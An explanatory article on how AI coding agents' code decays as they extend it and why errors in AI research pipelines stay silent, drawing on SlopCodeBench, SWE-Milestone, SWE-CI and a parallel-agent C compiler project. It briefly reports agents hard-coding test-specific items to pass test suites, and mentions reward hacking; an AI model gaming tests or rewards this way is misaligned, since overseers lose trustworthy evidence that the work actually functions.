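# Hard-to-maintain code from AI coding agents and the reliability of AI research infrastructure

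## What makes code hard to maintain, and what does AI research run on?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a loop, with little or no human typing. Agents can now build large programs in days. Some of these programs stay easy to maintain, but others become so tangled that neither people nor agents can safely change them. Software engineers worried about tangled code long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for it is decades old, but code is now written faster and people read less of it. Agents also write most of the code at AI laboratories, including code that trains and tests new models, where a mistake can change a research result without stopping the program.

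### How a coding agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model handles text as tokens, chunks of roughly a word or less that software turns into numbers. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between runs, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation each time. That software also offers the model tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as one that runs a command in the terminal.

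*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's agent, runs. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. To fix a bug, the model might request tools to open a file, search for every use of a function, replace four lines and run the tests, in turn. If two tests fail, the software adds the failure messages to the prompt, and the model requests another edit. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request. The procedure doesn't require the model to read the whole program before editing it.

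A model couldn't take in all of a large program at once. Its context window is the amount of text, input and output combined, that it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 100,000 lines of code, with no room left for the conversation. Recall also worsens as the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this effect in all models, though it is milder in some.

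An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, enough to fill its context window, so Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has the model write a summary, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that this may drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. The reason for an odd-looking line of code is an obvious example of such a detail.

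A new session loses more, because each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself carry over. Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably, and it may not follow even a short one. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The code itself persists and a new session can read it, but how much that helps depends on how readable the code is.

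The newest agents can do much more in a single run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Each subagent does one part of the job in its own context window and returns a summary, often of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This lets a team of agents do more work, but it doesn't fit the whole of a large program into any one context window.

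### Vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe programming with a language model without looking at the code. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, quotes the original post. Karpathy accepted every change unread, pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and worked around persistent bugs or asked for random changes until they went away. Karpathy called this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison reserves the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a programmer reviews the code, tests it and can explain it to somebody else, Willison considers the work ordinary software development, even if the model wrote the code.

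Willison has since found this distinction hard to maintain. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (May 2026), Willison admits to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production software, because they keep getting straightforward jobs right. Willison likens this to using another team's software without reading its code, but adds that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Willison also can't tell whether a project is any good by looking for the old signs of care, because an agent can produce one with a hundred commits, a polished readme and tests for every line in half an hour.

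### Maintainability and technical debt

Maintainability is how easily someone other than the author can understand, correct and extend code. ISO 25010, in the 2023 wording that arc42 reproduces, ties it to how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can modify the product. So the same code can be maintainable for one reader but not for another. An agent might be able to maintain code that a person finds unreadable, but only experiments can show whether it can.

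Duplication is the most obvious way to make code harder to change. If a shop's program calculates sales tax in four places, a new tax rate means four edits, and missing one creates a bug. Coupling is the extent to which a change in one part forces changes in others. The ISO standard calls for the opposite quality, modularity. *Maintainability*, a summary of the standard, defines modularity as a division into components that can change with minimal impact on one another. Coupling is a particular problem for an agent, which needs all the coupled parts in its context window at once.

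A single function can also grow too intricate. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its branches plus one. Here is a function, five lines long below its title line, that marks an answer in a test:

```python
def score(answer, correct):
    if answer is None:
        return 0
    if answer == correct:
        return 1
    return 0
```

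The function returns zero at the first `return` if the answer is missing, and one at the second if the answer is right. A wrong answer gets past both checks and reaches the last line. That makes three paths, or two branches plus one, so testing them all takes at least three cases. Adding one check each for alternative spellings, units, rounding and partial credit raises the count to seven. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what happens to agents' code as they extend it, treats a function as highly complex once the count passes 10, following the popular code analysis tool Radon.

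The remedy is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by merging the four tax calculations into one. People put it off because it produces nothing a customer can see. Technical debt is the extra work needed later to change code that someone wrote quickly or badly. *Managing Technical Debt* credits the concept to Ward Cunningham's 1992 report for the programming conference OOPSLA, in which he wrote: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." In the longer version of the passage, on the quotations page *Ward Cunningham*, he says a little debt speeds development as long as a prompt rewrite repays it, and he compares the time people spend on not-quite-right code to interest.

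Taking on technical debt can be sensible. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, asks whether a team took it on deliberately and whether that was prudent or reckless. When an agent takes a shortcut in a session nobody reviews, it creates debt that no person chose. Debt also accumulates by default. Under Meir Lehman's 1980 law, quoted in *Technical debt*, a continually changing program grows more complex unless someone works to keep its complexity down.

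### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test is a short program that runs some code and compares the result with an expected answer. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, and regression tests catch it by repeating the old checks after each change. In continuous integration, a server runs the tests automatically whenever a person or agent submits a change. Boris Cherny of Anthropic lists tests, automated reviews and automated refactoring among the guardrails for production code that Claude writes. Without them, he wrote in September 2026, "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain" (quoted in Willison's *409 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”*).

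Refactoring is on Cherny's list because most tests check only a program's output. O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* describes two hypothetical systems that produce the same output for every input, even though one has source code that is easy to modify and the other has source code that is nearly impossible to understand. Both systems would pass the same output tests.

Orlanski and colleagues give the more practical example of a code-search tool that an agent builds in five stages. The first stage covers only Python files. The agent can write Python's peculiarities into every part of the tool, or it can confine them to one component and leave a way to add other languages. Either design can pass the first-stage tests. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. With the first design, each of these additions requires rewrites throughout the tool. This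 problem was in the code from the start, but no first-stage test could have exposed it because it concerned requests that nobody had made yet.

### What AI research runs on

Research infrastructure is the code that prepares data, trains models, scores them and records results. The training pipeline is the part that turns data and feedback into a trained model. Every stage can fail loudly, with a crash or a warning, or silently, by producing a wrong result without either.

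The first step is data preparation, in which programs collect text or examples, clean them, and set some aside for testing. If a file lacks an expected column, the script crashes and someone fixes it within minutes. But if some test questions slip into the training set, the script still runs, and the model's score rises because it has trained on those questions. Liu's *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* describes this failure as common.

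Next, the training loop repeatedly feeds the data through the model, measures how far off the outputs are, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The loop halts at once if two grids of numbers have incompatible sizes, but a stray setting won't stop it. Suppose the settings file gives one learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but a different value typed directly into the loop overrides it. The run finishes normally, and the researcher credits the outcome to a learning rate the run never used. Liu calls this kind of mismatch configuration drift.

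A grader is the program or model that scores an output, during training or in a test. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from these scores, which are called rewards. A grader that expects a number may crash if it receives an empty reply. Liu describes a less obvious failure in an experiment testing a countermeasure to reward hacking, the practice of exploiting flaws in a grader to score well without doing the task. A bug makes the reward always zero, so the model behaves at random and doesn't hack the reward, and the researcher concludes that the countermeasure worked. Liu also reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked low on a benchmark because the scoring script accepted "$5" and rejected "5 dollars". The `score` function above has the same fault because its second check requires identical text.

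The evaluation harness sends test questions to a finished model, collects the answers and computes a score. If it can't reach the model, it stops with an error. But suppose 20 of 200 questions time out and the model gets 120 of the rest right. A harness that counts timeouts as failures gives a score of 60%, while one that drops them without warning gives 120 out of 180, or 67%. Either rule may be defensible, but if two models are tested with different versions of the harness, the seven-point gap looks like a difference between the models.

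The logs and the write-up come last. A charting script that can't find its results file fails with a message, but one that reads the wrong file still draws a chart that looks normal. In Liu's example, a researcher mistakes a file named `results_final_v2.csv` for the latest output, when it was made three weeks earlier, before a critical bug was fixed.

### Why research errors stay silent

Ordinary apps have silent errors too. A shop can undercharge tax for months, but its developers know what the tax should be, and eventually a customer or an accountant objects. In August 2026, Florian Herrengt sketched a project, also quoted in Willison's collection, in which nobody on the team can say where the data comes from and the model can't find the bug either. Even that team knows there is a bug, because users have reported it.

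A researcher runs an experiment because nobody knows the answer in advance. If a new training method raises a score from 61% to 64%, the cause may be the method or leaked test questions, and the score looks the same either way. Programmers call an independent source of right answers an oracle, and a new experiment seldom has one. Liu points out that a logging error can be mistaken for a deep property of the model. A chart also has no users who complain when it is wrong, and people are more likely to look for a bug when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them. These are reasons to expect a larger share of silent errors in research code than in an app, but they don't measure the difference.

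Liu notes that when the reward function is buried inside the training loop, nobody can test it separately. This kind of coupling makes an app slower to maintain, and in an experiment it can also hide the line of code that made the result wrong.

The worry about AI-written research code therefore depends on several linked claims. Agents write code faster than people can read it. The code decays as they extend it, until neither an agent with a limited context window nor a person who never read it can check it properly. Research results depend on that code, and its errors tend to be silent. Some of these claims could be wrong. Agents might refactor well enough to stop the decay, or good tests might catch the errors that people used to catch by understanding the code. People also made all of these pipeline mistakes before agents existed, so an error in a laboratory's code counts against agents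 only where there is evidence that an agent wrote it.

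## What happens to code when an agent keeps extending its own work?

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a task in a codebase that people wrote, score the result, and restore the original code before the next one, so a poor design choice in one task can't cause trouble in later ones. To find out whether agents' code gets worse as they extend it, researchers have to leave it in place and keep asking for changes. SlopCodeBench, the source of the code-search example above, does this with programs that the agent writes from scratch.

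### How SlopCodeBench works

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems by hand and divided them into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. They dropped any problem that a leading agent could solve in one go. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its folder from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code alone why the program is written the way it is.

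The specifications cover only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output format. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. It never sees the benchmark's tests, which might give away part of a design.

In the code-search problem, new search features can force a rewrite, just as new languages can. The first two checkpoints require only searches for exact text and regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, so a program can treat each source file as one long string. The third checkpoint adds patterns that depend on the structure of the code. For example, `$X == $X`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code, matches every place where a program compares something with itself. Finding these matches reliably requires a parser, which turns text into a tree of expressions and statements. The fourth checkpoint adds rules that select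 parts of that tree and automatic fixes that rewrite the matching code.

An agent that designed its program around strings can now rebuild it so that each kind of rule has its own component, or add one more branch to the existing search function, which is quicker. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues print, a function named `find_matches_in_file` had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

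The benchmark has three pass rates. A checkpoint passes strictly if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all tests from earlier checkpoints. It passes in isolation if the program passes all the new tests, even if it fails old ones. It passes the core tests if the program does what the specification explicitly describes or shows. Under strict scoring, one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail.

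### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also scores the code itself, regardless of whether it works. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass, using the cyclomatic complexity described earlier:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

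The square root keeps length from dominating the result. For example, an invented program has three functions with complexities of 4, 6 and 8 and lengths of 16, 25 and 36 lines. Their masses are 4 × 4 = 16, 6 × 5 = 30 and 8 × 6 = 48. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. If an agent then adds several features to the longest function, bringing it to a complexity of 20 and a length of 100 lines, its mass becomes 20 × 10 = 200. The program's total mass is then 246, and erosion is 200/246, or about 0.81.

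Much of that rise happens at a single step. If the longest function still has 36 lines and its complexity reaches 10, erosion is 0. One more branch raises the complexity to 11, and the function's whole mass then counts toward erosion. That is 66 out of a total of 112, so erosion jumps to 0.59, although the program is barely harder to read. This is a weakness of the measure, especially in small programs, where one function can hold much of the mass. An agent could also bring the score back to 0 by splitting the function into two pieces that a reader still has to understand together.

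Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, cloned or both ÷ all lines

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged, cloned, or both. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list for no reason. A line is cloned if it belongs to a block with the same structure as another block. If a program of 1,000 lines has 250 flagged lines and 150 cloned lines, and 50 of these are both, its verbosity is 350/1,000, or 0.35.

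### How the agents' code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none of them solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). It passed 28.1% of checkpoints in isolation and 66.8% on the core tests alone. So it usually built the main behaviour the specification asked for, but then failed on a less obvious case or on a problem left over from an earlier checkpoint.

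Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. The later checkpoints may simply be harder. No agent was given a clean program partway through a problem for comparison, so these figures can't show how much of the fall came from the agent's own earlier code.

As agents extended their own code, erosion rose in 77% of runs through a problem and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function went from 27.5 to 69. Duplication nearly doubled, but the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the extra verbosity came mostly from copying. Orlanski also concludes in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* that agents facing repeated changes copy and paste when they should refactor.

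The clearest case is a `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem called forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. It grew at every step, and eight checkpoints into the problem it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. By the formula above, its mass grew from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used `argparse`, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but the agent later replaced it with its own loop, which handled seven options one by one. Each option had two branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, for a total of fourteen branches built on the same template. The agent never wrote a shared helper function for them, so changing how the program reads options would mean making the same edit many times.

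### The comparison with human code

People write long functions too, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

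They also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history to see how fast the scores rose. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did per sampled commit in the human ones, and verbosity grew between six and seven times as fast. But the steps differ, because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while a commit may fix one line in a large, old one. The share of histories that ended worse than they began depends less on the size of the steps. For erosion, that share was 77% of agent runs and 53% of human projects. For verbosity, the gap was much smaller, at 75.5% and 68%.

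Some of the human projects may contain AI-written code. Orlanski and colleagues checked 321 of them with enough commits from before and after January 2024, and the typical project's erosion had risen by only 0.014. A bigger limitation is that no human programmers attempted the 36 problems. Maintainers have kept the human projects going, often for years, while the agents were told only to satisfy the specification. The agents' programs were far more eroded than maintained open-source code, but a hurried programmer with the same instructions might also have done badly.

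### Asking the agent for cleaner code

If the instructions were the cause, better ones should help. The standard prompt tells the agent that it only needs to solve the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt forbids oversized functions and warns against heavy nesting, long if/else chains and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

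| Model | Prompt | Strict pass rate | Isolated pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | standard | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
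| | plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | standard | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code much cleaner by these measures. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects. But in most cases the code started out cleaner and then decayed about as fast as it did without the prompts. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. So decay isn't inevitable, but we can't tell from one case what prevented it.

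The loss in correctness is less certain. GPT-5.5's strict passes fell from 29 checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop prompt, but the paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt, and strict scoring increases the effect of an early mistake. The isolated rate changed less, falling from 28.1% to 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and rising from 23.5% to 25.5% for GPT-5.4. The gains in cleanliness may also be overstated, because the anti-slop prompt names several of the habits that the verbosity patterns detect.

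### Newer models

Models have improved much since these tests, but their strict scores have barely changed. On August 5, 2026, the X user dexhorthy posted results from a smaller run with six of the problems. Tabbit (2026), a browser company that collects model reviews, summarises the post and labels its figures unverified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints (33%) under strict scoring. The open-weight model Kimi K3 passed eight when run through one hosting company and seven through another. Each model had a single run.

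Most of the difference between that 33% and 14.8% comes from the choice of problems. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the official leaderboard, rates four of the six problems as easy. On all 196 checkpoints, it gives GPT-5.6 Sol a strict rate of 14.29%, slightly below GPT-5.5's.

The leaderboard listed 34 runs in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the best strict rate at 16.33%, or 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 14.29% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 13.27%. Opus 5.5 had the best score on the core tests, 74%. Some tests check unusual cases that the specification doesn't spell out, which may partly explain the low strict rates. An agent can miss a strict pass by guessing differently from the person who wrote the test. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem to confirm that it was solvable in principle, but a low strict rate still isn't a direct measure of decay.

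Erosion also persists. On the leaderboard, it is 0.47 for Fable 5.1, 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.75 for GPT-6 Sol, all at a very high effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer. Three models appear at both medium and very high effort, and all three had lower erosion at very high effort. For Opus 5.5, erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the cost per checkpoint roughly quadrupled from $0.99 to $4.17, and the strict pass rate on tests fell slightly from 14.29% to 12.76%.

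The verbosity scores need more caution. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.16, lower than the human average, which would be a striking improvement. But the leaderboard also reports that 83% of Astra's lines match a wasteful pattern, and verbosity is supposed to include all of those lines. The two figures can't both be right under the published definition. Scores for the same run have also changed between versions of the page. In June, Snorkel AI gave GPT-5.5's run a verbosity of 0.27, with 25% of its lines flagged as wasteful. By November, those figures were 0.32 and 89%, while the run's erosion score stayed at 0.494.

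### Does an agent's earlier work cause its later failures?

Answering this question requires having an agent do the same task twice, once on top of its own earlier work and once on clean code. SlopCodeBench doesn't make this comparison, but *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, does. It takes stretches of history from seven open-source projects in five programming languages and groups the commits into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. A milestone changes about 27 files on average.

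In the continuous condition, the agent starts from an old version of a project and builds each milestone on its own earlier work. In the independent condition, it starts each milestone from the human developers' code. The best agents scored over 80% in the independent condition, but the highest score in the continuous condition was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The widest gap was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones are the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

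The size of the drop partly reflects how the score works. It combines recall, the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays low if either one is low. A typical milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent fixes 15 of the new tests and breaks 30 of the old ones, its recall is 15/17, or 0.88, and its precision is 16/46, or 0.35. Its score is then 0.50, even though more than 99% of the old tests still pass. A score of 38% therefore means that agents often broke old behaviour about as fast as they added new behaviour, or faster, though most of the program may still work.

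Deng and colleagues then looked at how the two parts of the score changed over time. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate until the end, but precision levelled off early because regressions piled up faster than the agents repaired them. For Opus 4.6, they followed the chain of events from each broken test through later milestones until the agent fixed it or the run ended. Most early failures were new, but a growing share of later ones came from mistakes in previous milestones, some of which stopped whole groups of tests from running. About 57% of the events in these chains traced back to logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program incorrectly. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, assigned these causes, so the exact share is less certain than the test results.

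Agents extending their own work typically needed fewer turns in the middle of a run than they did for the same milestone in isolation, because they were already familiar with the code. Later in the run, they needed extra effort to deal with accumulated errors. Agents that read more of the codebase before editing tended to score higher, and the worst results came from repeatedly editing the same files without running the tests.

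This is good evidence that an agent's earlier work makes its later work fail. It is weaker evidence about tangled code, because Deng and colleagues measured broken behaviour rather than code structure, and a bug in a short, tidy function can break everything that depends on it. The models they tested also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may leave fewer bugs.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, found a similar problem with regressions in a different set-up. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects (226 tasks in a later release, which *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses). Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the target is a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent changes the code to meet them. The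 benchmark then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had been passing. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. It is less clear whether the problem worsened over time, since regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. Newer models had higher main scores than older ones from the same company. The main score averages progress over the rounds and gives later rounds more weight.

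Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the human developers' code. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming. But for all 20, it scored worse on the maintainability index, a combined measure that takes complexity into account. The agents changed fewer lines than the developers did, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra changes went toward better structure.

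The agent's instructions are another possible explanation. The prompt tells the programmer agent to make only the necessary changes and not to expand the scope of the work, which discourages refactoring. It also forbids the agent from running tests, which coding agents normally do. *SWE-CI* therefore shows how often agents break things when they can't run tests within a round, and probably overstates how often they do so in ordinary use.

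### Do the measures predict what maintenance will cost?

Erosion and verbosity matter to a developer only if they make later changes slower or more error-prone. Orlanski and colleagues tested this in an appendix by checking how well different measures of the code at one checkpoint predicted the result at the next. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure of the code | Correlation with the next pass rate | Correlation with the next checkpoint's cost |
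|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Cloned share of lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion was almost no help in predicting whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint, and helped only slightly in predicting what that checkpoint would cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better. Changing the complexity threshold to 8 or 12, or giving length more or less weight, did not change this. Even the line count result has another obvious explanation, since programs get longer as a problem goes on and later checkpoints may be more expensive for other reasons.

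The prompt experiment also suggests that erosion is not a major cause of failure within a problem. The prompt cut erosion by more than half, but GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints. The prompt may have hurt performance in other ways that hid a benefit, for instance by diverting effort from unusual cases. But these results don't show that lower erosion made the next change easier.

Program size also complicates the claim that the architecture of agents' code decays. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) had MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, build five applications with the model Qwen-Coder 480B, using four versions of the prompt for each. For one application, the first version asked for a road-crossing game, and later versions added rising difficulty, a menu of levels, and coins for buying new character colours. An automatic tool then counted architectural smells, which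 are warning signs in how a program's parts are connected, such as two components that depend on each other. The number of smells rose almost in step with the number of lines of code (correlation 0.94). Zhu and colleagues call this a law under which quality collapses as volume grows.

The data from Zhu and colleagues can't support the claim that extending a program makes its structure worse. A program with ten times as many lines would be expected to have more smells even if its quality stayed the same. Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, is a fairer measure. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses it to study how adopting AI agents affects open-source Java projects. Density is still only a proxy for architectural erosion in that study, because erosion is a departure from an intended design, and open-source projects seldom record one. The study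 by Zhu and colleagues also has just 20 programs, and each of its four prompts reads as a complete new request instead of a change to the existing program. The number of smells didn't differ significantly between the four stages. The experiment is better evidence that a large agent-built program contains many structural faults.

Some human projects score high without being neglected. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the average agent program. Much of that comes from keeping a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn has an erosion score of 0.41, and projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub are slightly more eroded on average than hobby projects. Orlanski has written that the team uses the word "slop" informally, "without implying a judgment of overall code quality".

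None of this shows that tangled code is harmless. The longest problems have only eight checkpoints, and a program may need many more changes before a bad structure wastes more time than was saved by ignoring it. A large project such as a C compiler goes through hundreds of changes. The experiments also measured only the agents' spending and failed tests. No person had to find a bug in the 240-line `main()`, and a function that an agent can extend for another dollar or two may still take a developer an afternoon to understand. A direct test would have people and agents make the same change to a tangled and a clean version of one program, then compare their time and errors.

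## Why do agents lose the ability to repair programs they wrote?

In early 2026, Anthropic ran a trial much longer than the eight checkpoints in SlopCodeBench. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. By the end, the agents' fixes and new features frequently broke parts of the compiler that had worked.

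### How 16 agents built a compiler

Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, asked agents to write a compiler from scratch in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000 in usage fees.

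Each agent ran inside a short script that looped indefinitely. The script opened a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt telling the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and continue until the program was perfect. When the session finished, the script opened another with the same prompt, so the agent could run unattended. One agent accidentally ended its loop with a command that killed the script and all similar processes on its machine.

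Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To stop two agents from doing the same job, Carlini had each one claim a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. An agent working on how the compiler reads `if` statements might add `parse_if_statement.txt`. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control program git blocked it, and it had to pick another. After finishing, an agent merged in the others' changes, sent its own to the shared copy of the code and deleted the file. The agents had almost no other way to coordinate. No agent directed the rest, and each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

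This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to share out. But compiling the Linux kernel is a single task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If each trial rules out half of the suspect files, ten trials are enough to find one faulty file among 1,000. The agents could now check different files and work on different bugs at once. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

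The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, with some help from GCC on one of them. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

### Where the repairs stopped working

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules to keep changes that broke working code out of the shared copy. He still "tried (hard!)" to fix several of the compiler's remaining limitations and didn't fully succeed, as new features and bug fixes kept breaking working code. He concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". Carlini did not call the code beyond saving, as some forum posters did, and planned to keep Claude working on it.

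Some of the compiler's limitations did not come from the state of its code. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Opus could produce correct code for it, but the result was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler relies on GCC for that stage. Meeting the size limit may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 even if the rest of the program had been tidy. Regressions, by contrast, arise when a change conflicts with existing code.

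Regressions can stop progress altogether. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each repair introduces 0.2 new ones on average. Clearing them all takes 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 125 repairs. At 0.9 new faults per repair, it takes 1,000. At one new fault per repair, the total never falls, however many repairs the agent makes. An agent can therefore still be good at fixing individual bugs after it has lost the ability to repair the program as a whole. Carlini didn't measure this rate, but Deng and colleagues found that regressions in SWE-Milestone accumulated faster than agents repaired them.

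The compiler's overall design was sound. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who built Clang, another C compiler, reviewed the source code and its history. He found a well-documented, classic compiler structure that was in place from the first major commit, and called the result "a competent textbook implementation" of the sort that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

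Lattner mainly criticized several design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, where a person would have built something more general. skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026) quotes the examples, including a "toy" code generator, a parser that recovers poorly from errors, and hard-coded items that the tests need. Lattner considered the hard-coding the biggest problem because it suggests that the compiler won't handle programs outside its test suite well, and the project's bug tracker seemed to confirm this.

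A program can therefore have a good overall plan and still be hard to repair. It is less clear how much of the difficulty came from the agents' own code, because nobody asked the same agents to add the same features to an expert-written compiler of similar size.

### What a new session doesn't know

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about 140 a day, and each session began with no memory of the earlier ones. They spent significant time finding their way around the project, especially as it grew. Carlini told them to keep detailed readme and progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of approaches that had failed. But later agents couldn't learn from these notes anything that earlier ones had left out.

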